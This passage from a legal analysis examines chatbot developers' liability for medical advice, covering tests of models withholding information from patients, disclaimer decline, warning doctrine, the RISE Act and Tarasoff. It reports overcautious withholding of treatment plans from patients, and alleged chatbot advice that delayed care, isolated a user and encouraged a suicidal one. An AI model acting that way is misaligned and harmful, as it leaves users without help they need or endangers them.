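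Claude refused to give the patient a schedule in all five replies that Gringras graded this way. Each time, it warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous, listed signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, for example from a pharmacist or the retired psychiatrist's office. When a psychiatrist asked, Claude gave a schedule in all five replies but said that ten days was too short to be safe or lacked good evidence. Replies to the patient averaged 2.0 on the omission scale, and replies to the psychiatrist averaged 0.2.

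Claude could plainly produce a schedule, so this is good evidence of withholding but weaker evidence of carelessness. Gringras's own model answer describes the ten-day plan as an incomplete emergency measure, and no guideline endorses its schedule. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a gradual reduction tailored to the patient. A psychiatrist can watch for trouble and prescribe more of the drug, while the patient would follow the schedule alone.

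Under section 323, the patient would have trouble showing that the refusal left them worse off. The patient already knew about the danger, and Claude repeated the warning and suggested where to get help. The patient also could not have relied on a schedule that Claude openly declined to give. Using Gemini's rubric, Gringras and a second doctor each gave a similar later refusal an omission score of 0. That rubric is lenient toward any reply that offers a practical next step, but a defense lawyer would still show those scores to a jury.

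The patient's case would be stronger if they had been unable to get care through any route Claude suggested. In their question, they ruled out the family doctor and an early appointment with the new psychiatrist, but not the emergency department. If they had already tried the emergency department and said so, sending them back there would not have helped.

A developer whose model provides such schedules runs the opposite risk. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. They accuse OpenAI of, in effect, practicing medicine without a license. They would not have had that claim if ChatGPT had given a refusal like Claude's.

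### Where the legal argument outruns the data

The revised study does not support the claim in *Defensive AI* that the withholding is "deterministic", or its claim that developers enforce it through training. In a later run of the sedative question, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the patient a schedule in two of ten replies. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show wider gaps but found no support for this, though a test on five models could have detected only a very strong pattern.

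The legal paper also places the most severe withholding in cancer, stroke and heart cases. But in the revised study, the lowest completion rate for any scenario, 22%, came when a doctor asked how to tell a panic attack from a heart problem. In a case like the man's chest pain, the answer given to doctors is therefore weak evidence that a better design exists.

The results also don't fit the pituitary example well, because the model in that example hides a danger, whereas Claude explained the danger in the sedative case and withheld a treatment plan. For actions unlikely to trigger caution, the difference between answers to patients and doctors was small, which suggests that models gave both about the same amount of information when nothing in the answer seemed risky to share. A claimant alleging that a model concealed a life-threatening condition would need direct evidence from that model.

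Gringras also suggests that, because developers presumably know about the withholding and intend it, juries might award punitive damages, as one did against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). His later paper weakens this suggestion by presenting the gap as a failure to live up to the developers' published principles, which is closer to carelessness than to a deliberate choice. It also shows how a developer could miss the problem. Of the replies that Claude's checklist scoring marked as omitting something, Gemini's scoring marked 87% as omitting nothing. A developer that tests its models with a similar rubric might never see the omissions, but it could still be negligent for using a poor test, especially now that the study is public.

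### Testing the legal argument

Causation is harder to prove than Gringras allows. He says that a claimant who uses the increased-risk part of section 323 need not show that the harm would otherwise have been avoided, and cites *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978). In that case, a man with severe chest pain went to a Pennsylvania hospital where the heart-monitoring machine did not work. His wife took him to a doctor's office, where he died. An expert put his chance of survival with proper treatment at 75%. The state's supreme court held that once there was evidence of increased risk, the jury could decide whether that risk had been a substantial factor in his death. So under *Hamil*, a claimant can reach the jury with less certain proof, but the jury must still find causation.

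Many of the chatbot suits are in California, where the law is less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a California appeals court refused to let a patient recover for the loss of a chance of survival that was 50% or less. Washington's supreme court had allowed such a claim in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), in which a late diagnosis cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%.

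In the chest-pain case, if prompt treatment would have raised the man's chance of survival only from 10% to 40%, his family would probably recover nothing in California. In a state that awards damages in proportion to the lost chance, they might receive 30% of the full damages, or $1.5 million if his death counts as a $5 million loss. Gringras proposes deciding whether a warning would have sent him to hospital by asking what a prudent person would have done, and most prudent people would call an ambulance. Some courts use the same test when a doctor has failed to disclose a treatment's risks.

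The claim that vague answers keep users from seeing a doctor also needs evidence, and neither of Gringras's papers measures what users did next. The claim is plausible for a reply that says not to worry, but much less plausible for one that recommends medical care. Gringras cites a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used chatbots for medical questions did no better than a control group, although the models identified the conditions well when tested alone. That result does not show that the chatbots increased anyone's risk. The trial also suggests that a fuller answer may not help a user who doesn't know what to ask or which part of the answer matters.

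Gringras's argument about the scope of the undertaking is stronger. A developer cannot plausibly say that it only supplies general information when its model has asked about a user's symptoms and told him what they mean. But by the same reasoning, the model can limit what it takes on. If it says "I can't tell whether this is your heart, so call an ambulance," the man knows he still needs an assessment, which he would not learn from a model that silently left out heart attacks. Courts would probably look at the whole conversation, so a limit stated in the first message might count for little after months of confident advice.

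A developer also has good reasons to let its model tell doctors more than patients. Doctors can examine the patient, notice an error and change the plan. Drug law relies on similar reasoning when it reserves some medicines for prescription. These reasons apply well to treatment instructions, but they do not justify hiding a danger from patients, who need no medical training to act on "this could be a heart attack". The reasons also weaken if the model believes anyone who claims to be a doctor, since the restriction then stops only honest patients.

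The fuller answer given to doctors therefore shows that a different design is feasible, but it does not show that this design would be safer for the public. Under the risk-utility test, a court would have to weigh the benefit to patients whom the fuller answer would help against the harm from those who would misuse it.

### The pastor's lawsuit

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT gave him fewer disclaimers the longer he used it. According to the complaint, when he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, said when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By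 February 2025, it was allegedly interpreting his prostate test results without that advice and offering to help with a treatment plan.

ChatGPT later told Winters that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. When he described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it allegedly advised him to stay in his recliner and said his condition would be serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". Hours later, on July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors said his immobility had probably caused the clots.

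If the advice to stay in the recliner caused the clots, the harm is one of commission, and Winters does not need section 323. He would need it more for the claim that ChatGPT should have sent him to a doctor, and his account fits it well. He had depended on the chatbot for months, and its disclaimers became rarer without notice, much as the guard in *Florence* failed to appear. The complaint also says that ChatGPT isolated him from relatives who were urging him to get medical care, which resembles what happened in Gimbel's infirmary.

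OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. It could add that Winters had already consulted several doctors and had seen the chatbot's earlier advice to do so again. A rule requiring a referral in every answer about symptoms would have given OpenAI a better record to show a jury, but it might not have changed what Winters did, because people stop noticing a warning that appears every time.

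According to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters makes eight claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the court has added his suit to the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

No court appears to have held a developer liable because a chatbot refused to answer. Claimants have sued mainly over what chatbots told them, adding complaints about what the chatbots left out. In the overdose suit, the mother says that ChatGPT gave her son false information and "did not actively encourage him to seek help", Bloomberg Law reports. In another suit, a man is suing over ChatGPT's advice on treating his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental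 health crisis* (2026). A refusal is less likely to lead to a lawsuit, partly because when someone dies, the family may never learn that a chatbot had refused to answer that person.

A lawsuit over a suicide attempt could lead to a ruling on section 323. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, says that during a manic episode in March 2025 he wrote "I need you to help me", and that ChatGPT answered "I'm not going anywhere" without giving him a crisis line. He attempted suicide and survived. He also alleges that the chatbot encouraged him, so a court could rule in his favor without deciding whether failing to provide a crisis line would have been enough for liability. But if the court reaches the undertaking claim, it will have to decide whether a chatbot that promises to stay with someone in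 danger has begun to help him.

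## When does a warning protect the developer?

A developer can try to limit its liability by warning users. It might put a permanent notice under the chat box, or let the model decide during a conversation whether the user needs a warning. An adequate warning of either kind can defeat a claim for failure to warn, but it is much less useful against a claim that the developer should have built a safer model.

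### What makes a warning adequate

A maker must warn of dangers it knows or should know about. New Jersey's statute, as quoted by the state's Supreme Court in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), defines an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent person would have given and that "communicates adequate information on the dangers and safe use of the product". The warning has to describe what could go wrong and how to avoid it. "This chatbot can make mistakes" does neither for the man with chest pain, because it doesn't mention heart attacks or calling an ambulance.

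A well-written warning can still fail to protect the developer if people don't notice it or get it too late. In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1967), the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld a verdict for a woman who had taken Sterling's drug Aralen daily for about four years and permanently lost part of her sight. Medical journals began to link the drug to eye damage in October 1959, about a year after she started taking it. In 1960, Sterling added a warning to the product cards its salesmen gave doctors, but the jury could have found that doctors seldom looked at them. Sterling didn't write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after the woman had stopped taking the drug.

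A disclaimer in a chatbot's terms of service is a lot like the product card. A notice under the chat box is easier to see, but users see the same notice whether they ask about cooking or a medical emergency.

Sterling also argued that it had no duty to warn about a side effect that harmed only a few unusually sensitive people. The court disagreed, because the company knew or should have known that such people existed, and a doctor who knew the symptoms could have stopped the drug in time. AI developers may make the same argument about users who are prone to psychosis. Courts have sometimes excused makers of ordinary consumer goods, such as hair dye, from warning about rare allergies, because a label doesn't help people who don't know they are allergic. A general notice about psychosis likewise doesn't help users who don't know they are prone to it. But a model can detect signs of delusion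 during a conversation and warn the user then, so chatbot developers have a weaker case for being excused.

### Would the user have followed the warning?

A claimant also has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. That is hard to prove, particularly if the injured person has died, so some states presume that people read and follow adequate warnings (the "heeding presumption").

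In *Technical Chemical v. Jacobs* (1972), the Texas Supreme Court said the law presumes that a user read an adequate warning, which helps the maker, and that a user would have read a missing one, which helps the claimant. Jacobs had connected a can of refrigerant to the wrong part of his car's air conditioner, and the can exploded. The label had not mentioned this danger, so the presumption favored Jacobs. But evidence can rebut the presumption, and he lost because he admitted that he had not read the label.

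Chat logs contain a lot of evidence about whether a user heeds warnings. If the model failed to mention heart attacks, the man's family could rely on the presumption that he would have heeded a warning. The developer would search his chat history for earlier warnings that he had ignored. In *Raine*, OpenAI could use the help messages to argue that one more would have made no difference. Federal judges applying California law have generally refused to use the heeding presumption, so many of the people now suing over chatbots may have to prove that the user would have heeded a warning.

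### Warnings and safer designs

A warning usually does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out of the product. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a slightly larger rim. The tire had a prominent label warning against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. The tire exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld his award anyway, because a different design of the tire's inner edge would have made the explosion much less likely. The court followed the Restatement (Third), which requires the safer design if a warning would leave a significant risk that the maker could reasonably have removed. The Restatement explains that users can be inattentive or fail to understand a warning.

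Courts in some states still apply a comment in the Restatement (Second) that treats a product as not defective if it carries a warning and is safe when the user follows the warning.

If the rule in *Martinez* applies, a developer cannot defeat a design claim just by pointing to its warning. Suppose tests show that the model misses half the heart attacks that users describe. A warning to check important information might persuade some of those users to call a doctor, but a jury could still decide that the developer should have designed the model to tell more of them to go to the hospital. The warning would count in the developer's favor as one factor reducing the risk.

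### A standing notice or the model's own warning?

A model with discretion can warn about the particular danger while the user is deciding what to do. A warning such as "Tightness for an hour can mean a heart attack, so call an ambulance now" meets the requirements of content, prominence and timing far better than any standing notice could. The model can also mention the user's circumstances, such as the medicines he says he takes.

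The warning can also count against the developer because it shows that the system detected the risk, as with the help messages in *Raine*. This does little harm if the model then acts consistently with the warning, but more if it warns the man about his heart and then helps him plan a run.

A model can also undo its own warning by what it says afterward. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a drug company had printed warnings about a dangerous antibiotic but promoted it so heavily that doctors prescribed it too freely. The California Supreme Court held that the promotion could cancel the effect of the warnings. If a chatbot first mentions heart attacks and then spends ten messages telling the man that he is probably fine, a court could likewise find that the reassurance canceled the warning. The developer can't review those later messages in advance, as it could a printed label.

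Discretion also produces uneven warnings. If the model warns one user and not the next, the second user's lawyer can use the first conversation to show that a warning was feasible. A developer could reduce this risk with a fixed rule that makes the model name the danger and give the emergency number whenever someone describes certain symptoms, while leaving the rest of the reply to the model's judgment.

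### The decline in medical disclaimers

Models have become much less likely to tell users that they are not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma (not the Sharma who proposes licensing AI engineers), Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The questions were drawn from what patients search for online and covered emergencies, symptoms, medicines, mental health and test results. They asked each question three times in early 2025 and counted the answers in which the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

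OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included such a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers. The rate also varied by type of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. Across all the models, the rate for emergencies was 4.8%.

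Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four models' rates would be about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a much smaller one.

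The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. The distinction matters legally because a user who reads "see a doctor today" at least learns what to do, while "I am not a doctor" doesn't identify any danger. A model can warn well without any disclaimers, as Claude did about stopping a sedative suddenly in Gringras's 2026 tests. The study's researchers also used the models through an API, so they did not see any notices displayed in the companies' own apps.

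A claimant could still use these numbers as evidence that developers gave up a precaution they had shown they could take, much as Adam Raine's parents use OpenAI's old refusal rule. Developers might answer that better models need fewer disclaimers. In the image tests, the models that diagnosed more accurately did tend to give fewer. Sharma and colleagues see this as a danger, because people are more likely to trust a fluent and usually correct model when it is wrong. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is.

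Dropping the disclaimers may also weaken a developer's defense under section 299A that it never claimed a doctor's skill, because a model's confident answers to health questions can look like such a claim.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Disclaimers have had their clearest success in a defamation case. In 2023, a journalist writing about a lawsuit asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

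A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Judge Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's accusation as fact. She noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that he also admitted he had not believed the accusation. He had the real complaint and could check the accusation against it.

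Judge Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been at fault. OpenAI had shown that it worked hard to reduce false answers and warn users about them, and Walters had not identified anything a more careful company would have done. Walters argued that it was careless to release a model known to make things up. The judge replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that he could not have met that standard even if a reader had taken the statement as fact.

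Much of this reasoning does not carry over to physical injuries. In a defamation case, a disclaimer can change what the words mean to a reader, so that they are no longer defamatory. But someone having a heart attack can die from relying on the words "you probably have indigestion," whether or not a reasonable reader would call them a statement of fact. The actual malice rule protects speech about public figures and has no counterpart in a suit over a missed heart attack. Walters also conceded that he had lost nothing. The journalist had a document to check and no reason to hurry, while the man with chest pain has no such document and needs to act quickly.

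The part of *Walters* about fault applies more readily to a family's negligence suit. The family must also show what a careful developer would have done differently, and a judge who followed *Walters* would not accept the fact that models make mistakes as proof of negligence. But no other court has to follow the decision, because it came from a single trial judge. A family with test results and a workable alternative, such as a fixed rule for emergencies, would also have the evidence that the plaintiff in *Walters* lacked.

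### The learned intermediary doctrine

Makers of prescription drugs can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctors who prescribe the drugs. This rule gets its name from *Sterling*, where the court called the doctor a "learned intermediary" between the buyer and the manufacturer. If the company tells doctors about a side effect and its symptoms, the doctors have a good chance of catching it early.

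Sterling lost that case. The company blamed the woman's doctors for not keeping up with medical journals, but the court held that Sterling was liable if it had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn them, whatever they had or hadn't done. Under the rule, then, a maker can rely on a doctor only after giving the doctor a proper warning.

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit gave the best-known explanation of the doctrine in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). Prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently. A doctor knows both the drug and the patient, so can make "an individualized medical judgment" about whether the benefits are worth the risks. The drug's maker cannot make that judgment because it doesn't know the patient.

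Wyeth lost too, because nobody had made such a judgment. In May 1970, a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave Wyeth's oral polio vaccine to Anita Reyes, who was eight months old. The vaccine contained live virus, which in very rare cases causes polio. Two weeks later Anita had polio, which left her paralyzed from the waist down. Wyeth had packed a warning with the vials. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents, and no doctor was there. The court found that Wyeth had good reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine in "assembly line" fashion, so Wyeth had to warn the parents itself or make sure someone else did. The court upheld a $200,000 award.

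In *Perez*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided that the doctrine also fails when a company advertises to patients. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant in the arm, in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. The women who sued said that the advertisements praised its convenience without mentioning side effects, or the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The court traced the doctrine to four assumptions:

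- Direct warnings would interfere between doctor and patient.
- Doctors make the decision, so patients have no need to be informed.
- Drug companies have no way to reach patients.
- The subject is too complicated for patients to understand.

The court thought that advertising undercut all of these, except possibly the last. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on advertising in 1998, so they could hardly say they had no way to reach patients. A company that advertises to patients must therefore warn them too, but its warning is presumed adequate if it followed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Two of the seven justices dissented because they thought New Jersey's legislature had already adopted the doctrine by statute.

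West Virginia's highest court went further in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007) and declined to adopt the doctrine at all. A dissenting opinion (Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, 2007) criticizes the majority for dismissing the reasons for the doctrine as "largely outdated and unpersuasive". The majority also saw no point in adopting a rule that needed so many exceptions.

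Few courts followed, and West Virginia's legislature reversed the result. The Washington Legal Foundation's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) reports that the governor signed a bill on February 26, 2016, adopting the doctrine. Under *West Virginia Code §55-7-30*, a patient who sues over a drug or medical device warning must prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". That wording could still allow a claim like the one in *Reyes*, in which no such provider was involved.

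Texas had meanwhile rejected a version of the advertising exception. Patricia Hamilton took Remicade for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. During her first infusion, a nurse showed her a video by the manufacturer, Centocor, which did not mention that the drug can cause a lupus-like condition. She said she developed it, and a jury awarded her and her husband about $4.6 million. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed the award in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). Hamilton had decided on the treatment with her doctor before she saw the video, and her doctors already knew about the risk, so there was no evidence that a better warning would have changed what they prescribed. The court left open whether a company that deliberately misleads patients could still rely on the doctrine. It counted at least 35 states whose highest courts had adopted the doctrine in some form or cited it with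 approval.

### A model that a doctor uses

The learned intermediary doctrine best fits a model that advises a doctor, because the doctor can examine the patient, compare the model's suggestion with the results and reject it. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to prescription drugs and medical devices, so it would extend most easily to a model that the FDA regulates as a device. For other tools, the Supreme Court of Texas asks whether the maker reasonably relied on the intermediary.

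The developer would first have to give the doctor an adequate warning. A doctor can't tell from "May contain errors" which errors to look for. If the warning said "In testing, this model missed a third of heart attacks in patients who reported no chest pain", the doctor could order a blood test for such patients. A developer can only write a warning like that if it has tested the model, and the more discretion the model has, the more situations the developer must test.

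The doctor must also actually make the decision. If a hospital gives each doctor twenty seconds to approve the model's recommendation, the arrangement resembles the vaccine clinic more than an ordinary consultation. The Restatement (Third) requires the maker to warn patients if it has reason to know that health care providers will not be able to reduce the risk. A developer that sells its model as a way to save doctors' time may have reason to know this.

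States also differ on what a patient must prove about the doctor. In *Centocor*, Hamilton had to show that a better warning would have changed her doctors' decisions. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), which concerned a device for electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court held that a patient can also win by showing that the doctor would have told the patient about a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. California patients could make the same argument about an AI model if such a warning would have led them to refuse to let it influence their care.

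### A model that reaches the public through a deployer

A clinic may offer its patients a symptom checker without having any of its doctors read the conversations. The developer then cannot rely on anyone's medical judgment, so it would have to argue that it reasonably trusted the clinic to pass its warnings on to patients.

Texas law on ordinary products suggests what this would involve. In *Alm v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1986), which the Supreme Court of Texas discusses in *Centocor*, a cap flew off a soda bottle and hit a man in the eye. Alcoa had designed the machine that put the caps on, but an independent bottler ran it. The court held that Alcoa could meet its duty to consumers by showing that the bottler was properly trained and warned, knew the product and was able to pass a warning on. Alcoa lost because there was evidence that it had not warned the bottler adequately. In a later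 case, the court listed factors including how dangerous the product is, how reliable the intermediary is, and how burdensome it would be to warn users directly.

The last factor is a problem for developers. Alcoa had no practical way to warn people who opened soda bottles, but a developer can reach every one of the clinic's patients through its model. Having the model mention heart attacks would take almost no effort. A developer could let deployers change the model's name and tone but not switch off its warnings about emergencies. If it lets them switch the warnings off, it should at least require them by contract to warn patients in some other way. *Reyes* suggests that such a contract can be enough for a drug maker, provided the buyer actually gives the warning.

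### A chatbot with no professional present

When someone uses ChatGPT at home, no doctor acts as a learned intermediary, so the developer must warn the user directly. Advice to "ask your doctor" does not change this, because the man with chest pain can still take an antacid without asking anyone, whereas a patient cannot legally get Remicade unless a doctor prescribes it.

A developer might answer that users often take a chatbot's advice to a doctor before acting on it, and that if the doctor then makes an independent decision, the chatbot did not cause the injury. *Perez* weakens that argument in New Jersey. The court held that a doctor's involvement does not necessarily break the chain of causation, and it left the question to the jury. It also recognized that patients may arrive with fixed ideas and pressure their doctors.

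The same answer can be riskier for the developer in one setting than in another. A bare list of five possible diagnoses may be adequate for a cardiologist, who knows which one is urgent, but a frightened user needs the model to identify the urgent one.

### The RISE Act

A bill in Congress would give developers much broader protection when professionals use their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for a model's errors when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. The bill defines errors to include material omissions as well as false statements.

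To qualify, a developer would have to do three things before it deployed the model and keep them up to date afterwards:

| Requirement | What the developer would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Model card | A public description of the training data, testing, performance, intended uses, limits and safeguards |
| Model specification | The text that shapes the model's behavior, including system prompts, any constitution used in training, and instructions to human raters |
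| Documentation for professionals | A clear account of known limitations, ways the model fails, and suitable uses |

The developer could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and would not block state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

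The developer would also have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the model fails. It would lose immunity only if its delay caused harm after that deadline. So if a developer learned on June 1 that its model overlooks a certain kind of heart attack, it would normally stay immune for injuries during June, unless waiting was reckless.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the RISE Act does not create "blanket immunity" and that professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. But the bill would protect developers much more than the learned intermediary doctrine does. That doctrine only determines whom the maker must warn, so a patient can still sue over a defective design. The RISE Act would bar the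 design claim too. If the doctor had used the model sensibly and it still made a harmful mistake, the patient might have nobody to sue.

The bill would protect fixed rules and discretion equally, as long as the developer published them. A detailed behavior policy, which a claimant's lawyer can now use as evidence, would help the developer earn immunity. The bill would not protect a developer whose chatbot advises people at home.

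The RISE Act has not become law. In June 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, still listed the bill in the Senate committee to which it was first sent. Its proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### What if the model hides something from the doctor?

Both the doctrine and the bill assume that a professional can catch the model's mistakes, which is harder if the model filters what the professional sees. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarize patients' notes. A nurse writes "possible cardiac cause, needs urgent test" about a patient, and the model shortens this to "chest discomfort, follow up". The doctor reads the summary and sends the patient home, and he dies.

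The developer would have trouble relying on the learned intermediary doctrine. The Supreme Court of Texas says that a drug maker remains liable when its warning to the doctor is "inadequate or misleading". That rule concerns what the maker tells the doctor about the product, while the summary is about the patient, but the reason for the rule applies to both, since a doctor cannot weigh a risk that the product has hidden. Causation would also be easier to prove than in *Centocor*, where the doctors already knew about the danger. Here, the doctor could testify that the nurse's original words would have led to an immediate test.

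Some filtering is necessary, because a summary that includes everything is useless, and doctors who see too many alerts start to ignore them. The developer's best protection is to tell doctors what the model leaves out. This is easier with a fixed rule. If the model always omits normal test results, the developer can say so in one sentence, and a doctor who needs those results can look them up. If the model instead judges what is important, the developer can only describe its general approach and report how often it left out something serious in testing. The developer could also have the model mark each omission and link to the original note, so that the doctor could overrule it.

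Under the RISE Act, the developer might escape liability for the bad summary, because the bill's protection covers errors and an omission counts as an error. If the developer had instructed the model to soften alarming notes, it would have had to publish that instruction to qualify for the protection. The family could also argue that the doctor could not exercise the "independent professional judgment" that the bill's definition of a learned professional requires. The bill does not specify whether a professional still meets that definition when the tool has left out the facts.

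## Must a developer alert others when a user seems dangerous?

If a user tells a chatbot that he plans to hurt someone who has never used it, and then does, the victim or the victim's family may sue the developer for failing to warn anyone. The ordinary rule favors the developer, because people generally have no duty to control a stranger or to warn those he might harm. The main exception comes from a case about a therapist, and no court appears to have applied it to a chatbot company.

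### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

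Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court let their claim against the therapists proceed. The court said that nobody has a duty to control another person's conduct without a special relationship to that person or to the victim, and it found such a relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who determines, or under professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must therefore take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or telling the police. The court accepted that patients would lose some confidentiality when disclosure was needed to protect others.

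The campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff. They had heard about the threat and had briefly held Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with either him or Tarasoff. A chatbot company would probably cite this part of the decision first, because it means that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to warn.

The same court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a violent young offender although it knew he had threatened to kill some child in the neighborhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county did not have to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Under a similar limit that California's legislature enacted in 1985, a therapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient communicated a serious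 threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that have no such rule. The Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), even though the patient had told his psychiatrist that he wanted to kill his stepfather and later did. Washington's supreme court, by contrast, extended the duty to all foreseeable victims in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), including people the patient had never threatened.

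### Does the duty fit a chatbot company?

OpenAI has not examined its users, and most of them never treat ChatGPT as a therapist. In California, this is a serious obstacle to claiming that OpenAI had a duty to warn others. Under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), someone who sues a defendant for failing to stop a third person must show a special relationship or another recognized exception before the court considers whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a duty would be good policy. The US Olympic Committee in *Brown* owed no duty to young athletes whom a coach had sexually abused, even though it had power over the sport's governing body.

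Claimants will stress the company's control over its chatbot, since it can read conversations, flag them with software and close accounts. But closing an account leaves the person free, whereas a therapist can start the process of committing a patient to hospital. The relationship looks more like therapy if the user has confided in the chatbot for months. A developer that lets its model respond to such confidences, instead of making it refuse, therefore strengthens the claimants' comparison.

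*Tarasoff* applies if a therapist concluded that a patient was dangerous, or if a competent therapist would have. The second test is hard to apply to a company's reviewers, who belong to no profession with agreed methods for predicting violence. Lior points out that even trained psychotherapists struggle to show they can predict it. The first test is easier to apply if an employee read the conversation and judged the danger to be real. If only software flagged the conversation, the company can argue that no one concluded the user was dangerous.

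The claimant may also need to show that the user made a serious threat and that the victim was identifiable. Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother was as identifiable as Tarasoff, but his alleged delusion that she was plotting against him was not in itself a threat to hurt her. A user who writes about shooting children without naming a school has made a threat, but it may be too general under *Thompson*. A claim based on that threat would be more likely to succeed under Washington's rule.

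Suicide fits the doctrine poorly because the user and the victim are the same person. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that their daughter might kill herself. The psychiatrist could still owe the patient competent care, which is closer to what the parents in *Raine* claim OpenAI owed their son.

### Tumbler Ridge

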